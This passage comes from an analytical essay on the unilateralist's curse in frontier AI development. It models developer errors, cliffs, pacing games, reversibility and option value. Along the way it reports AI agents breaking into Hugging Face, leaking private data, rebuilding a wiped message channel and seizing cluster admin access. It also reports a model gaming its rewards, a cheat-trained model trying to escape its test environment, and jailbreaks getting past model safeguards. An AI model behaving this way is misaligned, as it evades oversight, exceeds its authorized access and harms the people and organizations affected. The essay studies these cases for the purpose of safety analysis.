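The last column is the most relevant to the model because it covers how companies look for danger through tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testers, and rewards for finding flaws. The gap between the top three and the rest predates this edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that the previous edition had also found the top performers pulling away. But positions can change quickly. Since that edition, Meta has climbed from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division,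 has dropped from fourth to seventh.

These grades measure effort and openness better than they measure judgment. None of the 37 indicators compares a company's past predictions of risk with what happened. The institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, so a company that works carefully but publishes little would score badly. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that declined might have misjudged the danger, or might have judged it correctly but disagreed with the proposal. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely models perform in use.

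Even the leading companies may not be careful in the sense used in the unilateralist's curse model. No company had tested the flagship models in the index with human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. The highest grade for preparing for extreme risks from future systems was a D+. The review panel also objected that companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

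Direct tests of models also find large differences, though they don't always match the grades. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, trying to get them to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It didn't get past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it got past those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Yet Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, had the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. A weak safeguard doesn't prove that a developer misjudged the risk, since the developer might have known about the weakness and released the model anyway. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports similarly large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

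### Companies that one person controls

One explanation for such differences is that companies' policies vary more when a single person controls each company, because nobody can temper that person's judgment. Suppose that three people with independent errors of standard deviation 1 run each of the five companies, and that each company acts on its leaders' average estimate. At least one company would take the −1 step 19% of the time. If one of the companies had a single controller instead, this would rise to 29%. The actual effect is probably smaller, because people who run a company together tend to share its outlook.

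Unusual caution has less effect than unusual optimism because no developer can pause the whole industry alone. If bold developers could reduce risk as easily as they can increase it, extra variation would do no harm on balance. One could argue that if AI is heading for disaster anyway, a wider range of policies at least offers a chance of escape. That would be a good reason to accept more variation if escape required a step that only an eccentric leader would consider. But in the five-developer example, somebody already takes nearly every good step, so escape doesn't depend on an eccentric leader.

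People who make this argument usually regard Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as individually controlled, and contrast them with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The grades fit that division, but six companies are too few to show that control is the cause. The second group also publishes more about its safety work, which raises a company's grade in the index. Mistral, which isn't usually listed as individually controlled, came last, and Meta improved without a change of controller.

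### When everyone's judgment gets worse

Differences between developers could shrink because all of them get worse at judging risk. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If this doubled every developer's typical error, the group of four careful developers and one careless one would take the step worth −1 70% of the time instead of 37%. The group would take a step worth −3 in 23% of cases instead of 7%.

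The careful developers' error rates would rise the most. Each would wrongly take the −1 step 16% of the time, up from 2%, while the careless developer's rate would rise from 31% to 40%. The careless developer would then be among those acting in only 57% of the bad cases, so restraining it alone would achieve less.

### A record of predictions

Forecasts that could reveal a shared error would also show which developers judge risk well, if an outside body tracked each developer's accuracy. The forecasts should also cover what happens after testing, such as whether a model takes a serious unauthorized action within six months. They would have to be numerical, so that developers couldn't reinterpret them later, and sealed, so that developers couldn't copy each other. Little in current safety frameworks can be scored, because their thresholds are rarely quantitative.

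Such a record could identify a very poor judge fairly soon. If the questions were as hard as telling a step worth +1 from one worth −1, a careful developer would make at most one mistake in twenty questions about 93% of the time, an ordinary developer 15% of the time, and a careless one less than 1% of the time. Because an ordinary developer would sometimes do this well, it would take more questions to separate good judges from average ones.

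The record of developers' past judgments should include steps they decided against. A developer acts when it estimates a step's value to be high, so the steps it takes are disproportionately ones it has overrated, and a record of those alone would make it look more optimistic than it is. If one developer takes a step that four others rejected, the outcome is evidence about the judgment of all five, at least if the outcome doesn't depend much on which developer acted.

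Developers should also forecast how their rivals' models will turn out. If a leading developer's forecasts about its own models were more accurate than anyone else's, its inside knowledge would deserve extra weight. If those forecasts were consistently too favorable, but its forecasts about rivals' models were not, the likely cause would be motivated reasoning. A leading developer might well show both patterns, and outsiders could then correct its estimates for its usual bias and still use its knowledge.

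## Is scaling a single yes-or-no decision?

Developers choose how large a model to train, who can use it and with what safeguards, and how fast to train the next one. Most of these choices have many possible settings, so a developer that misjudges a risk may go only slightly too far and do less damage. The simple model excludes this possibility because in it a step either happens or does not.

Some writers treat the choice as binary anyway. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI competitors as having essentially two options, restraining development or accelerating it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper grants that safety could be a continuous quantity but argues that governments actually decide between pausing and racing. The binary choice, combined with the assumption that a catastrophe can be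 worse than losing the race, produces two scenarios that an earlier model with continuous safety levels lacked. In one, both states would pause if they trusted each other. In the other, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

### Graded release in 2026

Developers' releases in 2026 were seldom all or nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

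Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards. When it launched the first such pair in June, filters sent requests to Fable 5 on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set these filters conservatively, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. For the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity while it worked to make the filters more accurate.

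OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages after the White House asked for a limited launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a release. On June 26, OpenAI gave access to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. After government testing and meetings, OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official disputed that the company had needed permission.

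OpenAI also had its own reason for caution. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI judged it to be below its critical threshold for cybersecurity. But such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives this uncertainty as one reason for the phased release.

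These cases count against treating every decision, including those by governments, as binary. A partial restriction can still have the effect of a total one. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, which essentially forced Anthropic to withdraw both from the market.

Graded access also addresses only part of the danger. It limits what outsiders can do with a model, but the developer's own staff may already be using it. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Someone refused access by one developer can also try another, so the opportunity for misuse depends on the most permissive developer with a sufficiently capable model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't grade access to them.

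### If the danger grows gradually

A small change to the model turns "whether" into "how much". Let x be the level of capability that a developer chooses, and let its value to everyone be

V(x) = bx − cx²/2

Here b is the value of the first unit of capability, and c measures how quickly the harm from each further unit grows. The best level is b/c, beyond which each further unit does more harm than good. At twice that level, the total value is back to zero.

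Suppose every developer knows c but misjudges b by an independent error e, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer that trusts its own estimate aims for (b + e)/c, which misses the best level, b/c, by e/c. The developer that aims highest sets the frontier. With five developers, the largest error averages 1.16σ, so the frontier overshoots the best level by an average of 1.16σ/c.

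The loss from missing the best level is c/2 times the square of the miss, or e²/2c. The square of the largest of five errors averages 1.8σ², so the expected loss is 0.9σ²/c. If one developer chosen at random decided for everyone, the expected loss would be 0.5σ²/c. The curse remains, but it is now a matter of degree. The expected loss with five developers is 1.8 times the loss with one, and a small overshoot does little harm because the curve is nearly flat around its peak.

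How much this matters depends on how large b is compared with the errors. If b is 3σ, five developers waste on average a fifth of the greatest possible benefit, while one chosen at random would waste a ninth. There is only a 0.7% chance that the frontier goes so far that the world would have been better off with no scaling. If b is σ, that chance is 58%.

The remedies can also reduce the loss partially. If each developer subtracted 1.16σ from its estimate of b before choosing a level, the expected loss would fall from 0.9σ²/c to 0.22σ²/c. If they averaged their estimates and all stopped at the level the average implied, the expected loss would be 0.1σ²/c. A developer that corrected by only half the right amount would still reduce the expected loss somewhat.

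### If there is a cliff

Now suppose catastrophe follows once capability passes a certain threshold. Developers can still choose any level of capability, but all that matters is whether they choose one above the threshold.

Each developer estimates where the cliff is and stops one standard deviation short of it. A developer goes over only if it has placed the cliff more than one standard deviation too far away, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, at least one goes over 58% of the time. The calculation is the same as in the earlier five-developer example, with the safety margin in place of the size of the harm.

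| Developers | Gradual danger: average overshoot (in units of σ/c) | Gradual danger: expected loss (in units of σ²/c) | Cliff: chance that somebody crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.9 | 97% |

With gradual danger, a second developer does not change the expected loss. It makes stopping too late more common and stopping too early less common, and the two effects cancel exactly because the curve is symmetric. With a cliff, a second developer nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the cliff, because the last column leaves out the benefits that developers lose by stopping early.)

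If all five developers widen their margin from two standard deviations to three, the chance that at least one crosses falls from 11% to 0.7%. For the group to be as safe as a lone developer with a margin of one standard deviation, each of the five would need a margin of about 1.8. That isn't much extra caution, but like the thresholds for a yes-or-no step, it works only if all the developers apply it and know how large their errors usually are.

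Developers approach a cliff over several models, so they can estimate its position more than once, which can make crossing it more or less likely. Suppose each of the five makes three estimates with independent errors. If each goes as far as its most favorable estimate allows, somebody crosses 93% of the time. If each instead averages its three estimates and stops the same distance short as before, somebody crosses 19% of the time. Proceeding in stages is therefore safer only if developers still take their earlier, less favorable estimates into account.

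Even a small chance of a cliff can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a cliff exists, crossing it causes a loss of 100σ²/c, and the five developers keep the one-standard-deviation margin. The cliff then adds 5.8σ²/c to the expected loss, compared with 0.9σ²/c from ordinary overshooting. So whether harm jumps at a threshold matters more here than whether developers' choices come in degrees.

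### The free driver

Climate economics has a close parallel. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) starts from the free-rider problem, in which countries cut emissions too little because each hopes the others will pay. Cooling the planet with reflective particles has the opposite problem, because one determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford to do it alone. Weitzman cites a rough estimate of $8 billion a year, and calls such a country a free driver.

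Weitzman also begins with a yes-or-no choice and then extends it to a choice of how much. Each nation has a preferred amount of cooling, and it loses λ for every unit above that amount and 1 − λ for every unit below it. He assumes that λ is more than one half, because too much cooling is more dangerous than too little. Any nation can add particles and, by assumption, no other nation can undo their effect. The outcome is then the highest amount that any nation prefers, just as the most ambitious developer sets the frontier.

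If five nations of equal size prefer cooling amounts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, then without an agreement the world gets 9, which satisfies only the last nation. If λ is 3/4, the losses total 19.5. They would total only 4.75 with no cooling at all, and 3.25 with the best amount, 2.

Weitzman proves that a vote can find the best amount if an increase needs approval from a share λ of the voters and a decrease needs only 1 − λ. In the example, λ is three-quarters. Four of the five nations would approve an increase to 2, but only three would approve a further increase to 3, so the vote settles on 2. A simple majority would settle on 3, at a total loss of 4. The proof assumes that every nation has the same λ and that losses rise linearly, assumptions that Weitzman calls very restrictive.

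His nations want different things, and none of them is mistaken. India might want more cooling than Canada even if both had perfect forecasts, so pooling evidence would not bring them to agree, although it would do so for developers that differ only through error. But the voting rule works in both situations. If the five developers approaching the cliff needed a three-quarters majority to go further, the second most cautious would set the level, and they would cross the edge 0.3% of the time instead of 58%. They would also stop an average of 1.5 standard deviations short of it, which might mean giving up a great deal.

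Weitzman is cautiously hopeful about geoengineering because nobody has to pay much to comply. Nations cutting emissions must first agree on who bears the cost, whereas nations limiting geoengineering need only agree on an amount. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a developer that holds back may lose customers and revenue, so a vote on the pace of scaling would also be a vote on who makes money. Frontier AI is also expensive to build, which limits how many developers can drive scaling, but each of them expects to profit from it.

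### Racing and pacing

A developer's choice of speed depends on what it expects its rivals to do, which the simple continuous model and the cliff both leave out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyze this as a game between two profit-maximizing developers. They wrote it soon after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk then voiced support.

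At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or society's readiness, advances at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the capability of whichever developer is ahead. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that depends on how far the frontier exceeds the threshold. The hazard may rise smoothly from zero or jump at the threshold, so the game covers both gradual danger and a moderate kind of cliff. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

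Until then, a developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value it actually has. Two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, from one of their examples.

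| Effective hazard | In the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not |

There are two cutoffs because a developer loses less by slowing down jointly than by slowing down alone. When both slow down, each loses the profit from its own progress but avoids the damage from its rival's, so its net loss per unit of capability is α − β. A developer that slows down while its rival races loses the full α. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough for both to prefer a joint slowdown but too small for either to slow down while the other races. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one developer has a small lead. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows until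 its determined rival catches up and then races, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing immediately.

Under pacing, the developer that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race a little further, then pauses or advances only as fast as safety does until its rival draws level. From then on, they advance together at the safety threshold. But if the frontier is already too far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and both developers race. Whether two developers cooperate might therefore depend on where they start.

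Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain, but none of them guarantees it. If the hazard rises linearly, racing can remain stable even when safety advances at almost the developers' maximum speed.

Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by supposing that a developer's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the developer deploys the model, after a fixed delay. A developer can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing remains impossible in the lower region, and it is possible in the upper region whatever the delay. Between the two regions, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing is possible only if the delay is no longer than a certain maximum.

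That maximum is very sensitive to the hazard. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the values above, pacing holds for delays of up to about 0.61 units of time, but with a hazard of 0.6 the limit falls to about 0.09. A system like Model 2 could therefore undermine cooperation even if Anthropic never released it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it.

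### Adding mistakes to the game

Both developers in this game know the hazard and where the safety threshold is. Neither misjudges anything, so the unilateralist's curse does not arise. When they race, they do so because of how each expects the other to behave, or because each correctly concludes that racing is in its interest.

As a rough calculation, suppose the cutoffs are still 0.5 and 1, the true effective hazard is 0.75, and each developer's estimate of it has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.25. Joint pacing would be stable if both developers knew the true hazard. But a developer that estimates the hazard at below 0.5 believes that racing beats joint pacing whatever its rival does. To make this mistake, a developer must underestimate the hazard by more than one standard deviation, so at least one of the two does so 29% of the time, as in the simple model. If the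 true hazard were 1.5, developers would almost never underestimate it by enough to make this mistake, just as naive developers rarely take the most harmful steps.

Mistakes about the safety threshold would cause a different kind of harm. If two developers each tried to advance exactly at the threshold, and each was as likely to place it too high as too low, the faster one would be above the true threshold 75% of the time. With five developers, the fastest would be above it 97% of the time. If the hazard rises smoothly, a small overshoot adds only a small risk. If the hazard jumps at the threshold, even a tiny overshoot exposes everyone to the whole jump for as long as the overshoot lasts.

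Developers might correct some of these mistakes if they could see how fast their rivals were moving. A rival that slows down even though this puts it at a disadvantage probably thinks the danger is high, and an optimistic developer could revise its own estimate in response, without having to reason from the decisive case. Secrecy would then both hide cheating and delay the evidence that could correct an optimist. A full analysis would have to combine these effects, and Fudenberg and Koh's game is a good starting point.

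### Telling a slope from a cliff

The forecasts that would reveal a shared error or a poor judge could also show whether danger rises gradually or steeply with scale. If predictions based on smaller or earlier models were consistently close to the results, the danger would probably rise gradually over that range. Large surprises would suggest a steeper rise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and behavior "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

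Once a model has reached the top score on a test, the test also can't show whether further change will be gradual or sudden. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an earlier Anthropic model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could automate research.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has a similar worry about biology. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest results as a modest improvement all around. He thinks this model is unlikely to bring a sudden change, but he expects some future model to do so and isn't convinced that the current method would catch it in advance.

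Smooth progress in skills can also produce a sudden increase in danger. Suppose that an attack requires twenty steps, all of which have to work. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the attack 12% of the time, at 95%, 36%, and at 99%, 82%. Someone who tested only complete attacks would see almost nothing and then a steep rise, but could anticipate the rise by testing the separate steps. OpenAI's browser tests were useful because they recorded the building blocks that GPT-5.6 found as well as its failure to combine them.

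AI research done by AI could create a cliff in another way. If each gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain half as large, the gains add up to twice the original. If each further gain is 90% as large as the last, the total is ten times the original, and at 100% it has no limit. A small increase in that ratio could therefore turn steady progress into runaway growth. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that this did not trigger its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagrees. But the ratio can't be calculated from the speed-up alone, because further progress may also get harder. Estimating it would require measuring, over several generations of models, how much each speed-up added to the next model's capabilities.

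Accidents are a third source of evidence. If danger grows gradually, minor incidents should become more frequent and more serious well before a catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 show that at least one kind of failure comes with warnings. But a sudden jump in danger might come with none, particularly if a model behaved well until it was capable enough to get away with something worse, so a period without incidents can't rule out such a jump.

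Developers could also state where they think the nearest cliff is, how uncertain they are and how far short of it they intend to stop. Whether that margin is large enough depends on the size of their errors, and the differences between their estimates of the cliff's location would give a minimum estimate of that size. If those estimates differed by more than the planned margins, at least one developer would be planning to go past the point where another expects a catastrophe.

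## Can a step in AI development be taken back?

A developer that takes a harmful step does less damage if it can notice the mistake and undo it. The 58% figure in the five-developer example doesn't account for this. With a true value of −1, the expected loss is also 0.58. If somebody always noticed the harm and undid the step when a quarter of the damage was done, the expected loss would fall to about 0.14. If they failed to notice one time in five, it would be 0.23, because the undetected fifth of cases would do as much harm as the other four-fifths combined.

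### From a training run to a loss of control

AI steps differ greatly in how much of them a developer can undo:

| Step | What the developer can still stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The run itself, by halting it or returning to a saved version | Anything the model has already done outside |
| Offering a hosted model | All further use, within hours | What users have already made or learned with it |
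| Publishing weights | Downloads from its own page | Every copy that others have made |
| Revealing a method | Nothing, though a defense may exist | The method, which may work on later models too |
| Losing control of a system | Only what the system fails to prevent | Possibly everything |

Developers can undo a stretch of training because they save copies of a model as they go. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic returned to a copy from before the behavior appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks that had led to it.

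Developers also halted training in the summer. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for rewards) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a consensus that no developer can risk slowing down alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic evidently could for a few weeks.

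A halt can't undo what a model has already done. During the July incident, agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, an act closer to publication than to training.

Hosted models, which stay on the developer's servers, are nearly as easy to stop. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign users from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't identify those users in real time, so it cut off everyone. It restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the order.

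It is less clear how much danger the withdrawal removed. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, though others can check it by running those models. In general, withdrawing a hosted model helps only until somebody else offers an equally capable one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best models with published weights are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

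Casper and colleagues also compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Websites can remove published weights, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can still find copies elsewhere. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found that other people had repackaged each modified model in its survey 2.4 times on average, so copies remain after a website removes the original. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer has no central point from which to observe use,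 so it may not learn of harm the model causes. The developer can reduce this problem by offering the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights only after watching how people use it.

A method is harder still to take back, since it needs no file and may work on models that don't exist yet. The governments that had kept the hydrogen bomb's design secret couldn't make the *Progressive*'s readers forget it. Attack methods are a partial exception. Anthropic trained a filter that now blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but no filter would protect against a cheaper way to train dangerous models.

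So far, developers have regained control after partially losing it, but OpenAI's first attempt to do so in July failed. Its agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal software service, and by July 8 OpenAI had rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. The agents set up a new message board and regained access to the internet the same day, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI began stopping the runs only on July 19, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. With a more capable system, an attempt to stop the runs might fail too.

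### The optimist decides again

The developer that took a harmful step, usually the most optimistic one, may also be the only one able to undo it. Suppose that in the five-developer example, each developer that acted gets a second, independent and equally accurate estimate after a quarter of the harm has occurred, and continues if the average of its two estimates is positive. At least one developer would continue in 40% of the cases where any had acted. The expected loss would be 0.32, more than twice the 0.14 expected with a reliable reversal.

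An outside body with one fresh estimate of its own would let the harmful step continue only 16% of the time, reducing the expected loss to 0.21. It would also mistakenly reverse 16% of steps worth +1. Anthropic thought the June order was a mistake of this kind and called it a misunderstanding.

### One moment is enough

A decision to hold back isn't final, because the same developers can reconsider the step next month. If the five face the decision four times and make fresh errors each time, the chance that at least one of them acts rises from 58% to 97%. The figure is the same for the twenty nations in the geoengineering case, because five developers deciding four times also have twenty chances to make the mistake. Even a lone developer who faced the decision four times would have a 50% chance of taking the step.

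It is an extreme assumption that a developer's errors are independent from one occasion to the next. If developers repeated their first judgments, they would still take the step 58% of the time. If a developer's errors on different occasions had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 90%.

An irreversible step only has to be taken once. A reversible step can also add up to a large loss if people keep repeating it. Four independent decisions, each with an expected loss of 0.14, bring the total back to 0.58. But once somebody has taken the step and seen the harm, everyone should know much more about its effects than they would have learned by holding back.

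Developers also need to be more cautious each time if the decision comes up repeatedly. To keep the chance of the harmful step at 16%, the same as for a lone developer, each of the five would need a threshold of 0.83 if the decision came up once, and 1.38 if it came up four times with new errors each time.

If a pause has no fixed rule for ending it, the developer has to keep deciding whether to continue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. A rule that says in advance what evidence would end a pause makes it less likely that a brief period of optimism will end it. Anthropic once had a rule for starting a pause but rolled it back in February, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra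 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### What waiting is worth

Keeping a choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area. Development rules out preservation later, so preserving the area for now is worth more if people expect to learn something in the meantime. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies. A company may do well to delay an investment it couldn't recover, even when the investment already looks profitable.

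Suppose a step in AI development is equally likely to be worth +1 or −2. Which value is correct becomes known after a year, and by then a tenth of the gain or loss has already occurred.

| Choice | If the step is good | If the step is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act for good | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Act now, reverse if bad | +1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Wait a year, act if good | +0.9 | 0 | +0.45 |

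Waiting is slightly better here than taking a reversible step, and both are far better than taking an irreversible one. If the choice were now or never, an irreversible step would be worth taking when it was more than 67% likely to be good. With the option to wait, that threshold rises to 95%. For a reversible step, it is 67% even with the option to wait, so a developer that can really turn back has much less reason to wait.

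The value of 0.45 for waiting depends on being able to learn the answer without acting. If acting is the only way to learn it, waiting is worth nothing and acting reversibly becomes the best choice.

The developers also share the option to wait, and any one of them can take it away from the rest by acting irreversibly. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival does so during the year, whether or not the step is good. Waiting is then worth −0.025 instead of +0.45, though it is still better for everyone than acting irreversibly oneself.

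### The risk that continues during a pause

A pause can also be dangerous, depending on where the risk comes from. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, distinguishes state risks, which accumulate with time spent in a vulnerable state, from transition risks, which come from making a particular transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this distinction to AI. Creating the first superintelligence would carry a transition risk, and delaying it would give state risks, such as those from other technologies, more time to accumulate.

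*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines how the speed of technological progress affects the risk of catastrophe. With state risk, the chance of catastrophe in any year depends on the level of technology. If progress stops at a level where that chance is 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% over the first decade and 63% over the first century, and it approaches 100% over time. Faster progress lowers the total risk if later levels are safer, because it shortens the time spent at the dangerous ones.

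Transition risk comes from development itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly risk as proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time needed to make the same advance but multiplies the yearly risk by 2 to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the total doubles, and if it is one half, the total falls by 29%. Stopping development avoids the risk of every later transition.

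A pause therefore suspends the transition risk but leaves the state risk in place. Suppose the next model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which safety work could cut to 5%, and would then end a background risk of 1% a year. A pause to do that work is worthwhile if it lasts less than about five years.

Published weights create a state risk that pausing training cannot remove. Hosted models create a smaller state risk. The developer still holds the weights after withdrawing access, and someone could steal them. Other developers also add to the risk. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities behind the July break-in.

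Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who care only about survival should often welcome faster progress. In the 2025 version of their paper, they likewise find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But these results concern technology as a whole. In the 2024 version, they grant that it may be safer to speed up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens. A pause in AI capabilities that lets safety research continue is selective in the same way, so the paper is a better argument against general stagnation than against such a pause.

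Fudenberg and Koh's game assumes such a pause, since the safety threshold keeps advancing while developers wait. But a disaster can still happen during the wait. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, two developers a quarter of a unit past the threshold would have to stand still for half a unit of time. They would face a 36% chance of disaster before safety caught up.

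### Learning by release and the first critical try

OpenAI has long argued for learning from gradual release. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that releasing successively more powerful systems gives developers experience and gives people and institutions time to adapt. In terms of the option example, he thinks some of what matters can be learned only by acting, so a series of small, reversible steps is better than waiting and then taking a large one. The GPT-4o update supports his argument, since OpenAI learned from real use and rolled the update back.

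Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject this for the most important step. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test their methods on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must work the first time on a system that could. They compare this to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repair after launch. If they are right, earlier steps may be worth +0.4, but the decisive one belongs in the row for acting permanently, whatever the developer intends.

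Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the most direct reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn something useful from earlier experiments and failures.

How much they can learn depends on whether weaker systems have the same flaws. Say the critical system would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers learned nothing beforehand, and each of five earlier failures lets them remove a fifth of the remaining risk. The chance falls to 26%. If half of the original risk comes from flaws that appear only in the critical system, it falls only to 53%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share.)

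Anthropic has shown that developers can produce some failures on purpose. It trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat on, then put it in simulated versions of the year's break-ins. The model tried to escape its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave as much. Information like this makes waiting valuable, because Anthropic got it without endangering a real company. But we can't tell from it whether a much more capable model would reveal its flaws in a simulation.

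Other results from 2026 give Yudkowsky and Soares some support. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during one test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. So a model's behavior in one setting can be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Fixing a visible flaw may also teach a model to hide it. Anthropic changed the design of its new training monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

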